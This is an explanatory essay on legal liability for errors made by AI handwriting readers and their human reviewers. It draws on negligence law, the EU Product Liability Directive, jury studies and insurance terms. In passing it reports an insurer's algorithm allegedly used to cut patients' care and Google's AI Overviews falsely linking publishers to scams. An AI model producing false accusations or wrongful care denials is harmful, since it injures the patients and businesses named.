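A court deciding whether an organisation was careless has to ask which precautions it should have taken. The best-known American answer comes from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

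B < P × L

This closely resembles the cost rule for review, except that the simple formula compares the cost of a check with the whole expected loss, as if reviewers caught every error and added none. The table uses the earlier figures: a review costs $0.20, an error costs $50, and the clerk catches 90% of errors and introduces errors into 0.5% of correct readings.

| Chance of error | Expected loss (P × L) | Net loss a review prevents | Check due, simple formula | Check worthwhile, cost rule |
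|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.10 | −$0.16 | No | No |
| 0.6% | $0.30 | $0.02 | Yes | No |
| 3% | $1.50 | $1.11 | Yes | Yes |

When the chance of error is 0.6%, the simple formula would make an office negligent for skipping a check that costs ten times as much as it saves. The office could answer that the formula should count only the harm its reviewers would actually have prevented. It would then need evidence of how often they catch errors and how often they change correct readings to wrong ones.

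The formula is a guide to reasoning, and juries do not normally calculate it. Courts in other countries weigh similar factors without using the formula. In every version, L must include the losses of the people affected.

Even a careful office lets some errors through. In the batch of 10,000 fields, the confident readings weren't worth reviewing, although they contained 16 errors costing $800 in total. Under negligence law, the office owes nothing for those errors if it was reasonable not to review the readings, so the people affected bear the $800. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the office would have to pay. Reviewing the readings still wouldn't be worthwhile, so the choice between the two rules mainly affects who bears the loss.

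### Four ways the same overdose could happen

Suppose a doctor writes 5 mg, the patient receives 50 mg and the overdose causes an injury. The clinic bought its handwriting recognition system from a provider and employs its own reviewers. Few courts have ruled on the review of AI output, so the answers below are based on general principles and could differ between countries.

If the machine flagged its reading of 50 mg and a reviewer carelessly approved it, the clinic is probably liable. Carelessness is easy to prove if the image clearly shows a 5. If the stroke is ambiguous, the question is whether the reviewer should have called the doctor. It doesn't help the clinic that the reviewer had only a few seconds, because the clinic set that pace. The provider has a good defence, since its product flagged the reading as uncertain. The patient could still argue that the product's design was at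 fault, for example if the screen made accepting the machine's reading much easier than typing another one.

If the machine misread a dose as 50 mg with 99.8% confidence and nobody checked it, there is no reviewer to blame, and the claim against the clinic is about how it set the threshold for review. A clinic that tested the machine on its own prescriptions and audited the doses it accepted is in a much better position than one that kept the default setting. Even that may not be enough for doses, since checking almost every one can be worthwhile if a second person confirms each correction. The provider is also more exposed to liability than if the machine had flagged the reading. If readings with a score of 99.8% are wrong far more often than once in 500, the clinic relied on a misleading score to decide which doses it could safely leave unchecked.

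The clinic is in the weakest position if the machine flagged the dose but somebody released it because the queue was full. The clinic knew the reading was doubtful and skipped a check that its own rule required. Not having money for overtime would be a poor excuse, because in the earlier example reviewing very doubtful fields saved far more than it cost, even when each error cost only $50. US courts generally treat breaking an internal rule as evidence of carelessness, not as proof. The clinic could argue that delaying the medicine would have been more dangerous, but it would have to explain why nobody phoned the doctor. The provider might share the blame if its software released fields awaiting review by default.

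Finally, the reviewer may have changed the machine's correct reading of 5 mg to 50 mg. A product claim will then probably fail, because the machine made no error. The clinic is liable for the reviewer's carelessness, and the patient's best evidence is the clinic's log, which shows the change. The clinic also couldn't easily argue that more checking is always more careful, because the clerk in the earlier example made the machine's confident readings less accurate.

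Between US banks, the bank that encoded the wrong amount on a cheque has to cover the loss in all four situations.

### Thresholds, staffing plans and logs as evidence

The records an organisation keeps to run its review process can help either side in court.

| Record | Helps the claimant if it shows | Helps the organisation if it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A default nobody tested, or a change made to shorten the queue | A target error rate, tested on the organisation's own documents |
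| Staffing plan | A workload that left a few seconds for each check | Extra reviewers for busy periods |
| Log | That a reviewer approved a clear error in two seconds | That two people typed the same reading independently |
| Tests with planted errors | A low catch rate that nobody acted on | That reviewers caught most of the errors |

Measuring what share of errors reviewers catch can create evidence against an organisation. A clinic that learns its reviewers miss half of all errors and changes nothing is in a worse position than one that fixes the problem. Not measuring is hardly safer, because a claimant can then ask how the clinic knew that its main safeguard worked.

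A US case over an AI system called nH Predict gives some idea of what claimants can obtain. The system compares patients with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes what happened to the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His family and others sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The company says the tool only helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In 2025 the court dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue.

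The plaintiffs claim that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody tested the other 9,980, and people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%. An audit of randomly chosen denials would have narrowed that range considerably.

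The newsletter also reports that internal documents set staff a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the court accepts this evidence, it would suggest that the human reviewers had little freedom to depart from the algorithm's projections.

According to the National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), a court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how its AI tool works, how it was developed and overseen, and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers documents on staff training and government investigations. The court refused requests for documents on the tool's financial benefits to the company and on employee incentives, although incentives can affect whether a reviewer is willing to overrule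 a machine. These rulings only concern evidence, and the court hasn't decided whether UnitedHealth is liable.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

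A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. How this applies to handwriting recognition software is unsettled. Such software is widely known to make mistakes, so one misread dose doesn't necessarily prove a defect. A patient would have a stronger case if the software had output a dose for a blank part of the page, or routinely gave high confidence scores to doses it had misread.

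The claimant may need the provider's test results to show this. Under the directive, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court will presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
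- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

A court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but the case is too complex to prove. The provider can try to disprove any of these presumptions. If it claims that its reader is reliable but never kept its test scores, national courts will have to decide whether the missing records count as a failure to disclose, because the directive has no rule on this.

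A provider can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be difficult to prove for prior-driven errors, because researchers have already described them in detail.

Human review does little to protect the provider of a defective handwriting reader. The provider owes the patient just as much if a third party, such as the reviewer, also made a mistake, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the clinic. The directive also stops providers from using a contract to limit what they owe the injured person.

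These rules don't cover the clinic's own mistakes if it only bought the reader. The clinic counts as a manufacturer if it built the reader for its own use, or substantially modified one and put it back into service. Retraining the model to read a different kind of document might be a substantial modification. Changing a threshold rarely would be, because a provider that lets customers adjust it should already have considered the risks.

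The directive treats a misread dose and a misread payment very differently:

| | 5 mg read as 50 mg | €300 read as €3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Physical injury | Lost money |
| Covered by the directive | Yes, including resulting costs and lost earnings | No |
| Negligence claim | Widely available | Restricted in many countries |
| Most likely defendant | The clinic, the provider or both | The bank, under its contract with the customer |

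The list of losses covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Purely financial loss isn't on the list, and the directive's preamble rules out claims for it. Only individuals can claim, so a bank or company that lost money because of a faulty reader would need another legal basis for its claim. A customer who fell ill with stress after losing the €2,700 might have a claim, but would have to prove that the reader's defect had caused a recognised illness.

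A family historian might be able to use the data provision if their software replaced a correct transcription with a wrong one. The lost text would have to count as destroyed or corrupted data, and courts have not yet decided whether it does.

### Uneven national rules

EU countries have to pass their own laws to put the directive into effect. By June 2026, ten countries had published draft bills but only Hungary had adopted a law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline of 9 December, but the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not published a draft.

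Claimants can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the existing national rules. Courts should interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient might also be able to sue the state for the delay. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out that old and new rules will apply side by side for years even in countries that met the deadline, because products put on the market before the change stay under the old rules.

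In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have given people better access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and made it easier to link a defendant's carelessness to the system's output. It could have helped people sue deployers such as the clinic, whose mistakes the product rules don't cover. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). A patient who blames a clinic's threshold or staffing therefore still depends on national law, which differs from country to country.

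The UK might follow the EU on software. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report isn't due until late 2027. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

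### A German ruling on AI-written answers

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), said that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally free whoever made it from liability. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, which had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. Google argued, as AI providers often do, that sensible users knew they had to check such text and that the links let them do so, but the court rejected this defence.

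The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. German law makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has reported an obvious violation, but these overviews contained claims that none of the linked pages made. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the main source cited didn't mention the publishers. The court also reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages hadn't made the false claims.

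A similar argument could apply to an archive that publishes unchecked transcriptions. Some models added names to lists in the records of Uruguay's dictatorship. If an archive published such a list and it falsely named a living person as an informer, the archive couldn't blame the document, because the name wasn't in it. The court stressed that Google could have compared its text with the underlying pages, and an archive can compare a transcription with the document's image even more easily. A warning that the text is unreviewed might help the archive, because the overviews' lack of any warning counted against Google, but it might not be enough for an accusation that serious.

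The ruling is a limited guide to compensation because the court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims but didn't award damages. The publishers had also complained before going to court, so the judges could leave open whether a provider has to check such text before anyone complains. Google told reporters that the decision wasn't final, and Security Management reports that the company plans to appeal.

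Other German courts have reached compatible results on different legal grounds. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable but dismissed the case because the overview wasn't false. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question for the whole country. Vetrugno concludes that any company that offers a generative system to the public is responsible for what it produces. That conclusion is too confident while the appeals are pending.

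### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

A reviewer can be blamed for an error that other people's decisions made likely. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

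When someone claims compensation for an error, the employer usually pays, not the reviewer. But reviewers can lose their jobs, or their licences if they are professionals, and some face prosecution. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The usual reply is that someone with real authority over an output should answer for it. A pharmacist who can refuse a prescription or phone the doctor isn't being blamed for something outside their control. The family of a patient who took eight times the maximum dose has good reason to blame both the pharmacist and the doctor. Experiments have also found that holding people accountable for their accuracy can reduce automation bias.

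Both arguments can be right, but about different jobs. A clerk has little real authority if they see one cropped image for 3.5 seconds, without the rest of the page or the option to mark it illegible. But a clerk who sees the whole cheque, has enough time and still approves a reading of 3,000 beside a clear 300 deserves some of the blame. In either case, the organisation should answer for the conditions, because only it can change them.

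### Mock juries and overruled AI

Reviewers also have to consider how a jury will view a disagreement with the AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

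| What participants learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist didn't | 73% | 79% |
| The same, and half of the AI's alerts were false | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged radiologists considerably more harshly when they had disregarded a correct AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave radiologists no significant protection. Telling participants about false alerts clearly helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, but in the cancer case the difference could have been due to chance.

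The experiment suggests how a log could influence reviewers, although it doesn't reproduce a trial, in which jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. If reviewers know that a record will show every correct reading they changed, they may feel safer accepting the machine's answer, and their catch rate could fall. The organisation can reduce that pressure by recording how often the machine is wrong on flagged fields. In the earlier example, 30% of the very doubtful readings were errors. Jurors who knew that figure might understand why a reviewer had distrusted a reading that turned out to be right.

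Agreeing with the AI isn't always the safer choice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. Accepting the advice made the physician look more reasonable when the AI recommended standard care, but rejecting it didn't help in the same way when the AI recommended an unusual dose. A reviewer who approves a common dose that the machine read correctly is therefore in a good position, but jurors may not give much credit to a reviewer who rejects an unusual one.

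### Vendor terms and insurance

The contract between provider and deployer often puts most of the risk on the deployer. OpenAI's consumer terms from December 2024, for example, require users to check the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. They also cap OpenAI's liability at a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. Business contracts vary, but fee-based caps are common.

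Suppose a clinic pays $12,000 a year for its handwriting reader and has to pay an injured patient $450,000. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, the clinic could recover at most $12,000 from the provider, even if the reader caused the whole loss. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it. Under the EU's new directive, the patient could claim the full amount from the provider if the reader was defective.

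A clinic with enough bargaining power can ask the provider to promise, for example, that on an agreed sample of the clinic's prescriptions, no more than 1% of readings with scores above 99% will be wrong. Both sides could then test whether the provider had kept the promise. A general promise that the handwriting reader is "accurate" would be much harder to enforce.

The clinic may expect its insurer to cover the rest, but some policies now exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some other policies, including professional liability, that covers almost any use of AI. Under Verisk's exclusions, a vision-language model that reads handwriting probably counts as generative AI because it writes text, but a traditional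 recogniser, which picks the most likely character, may not. A clinic that replaced a traditional recogniser with a more accurate vision-language model could therefore lose its cover without noticing.

Insurers have also started to sell policies specifically for AI errors. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer one, developed by Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer expected. If an update raised the error rate in an office's accepted readings from 0.2% to 2%, such a policy could cover the additional errors, but not the 0.2% expected from the start. The office would have to show when the rate changed, which it can do only if it audits its accepted readings regularly.
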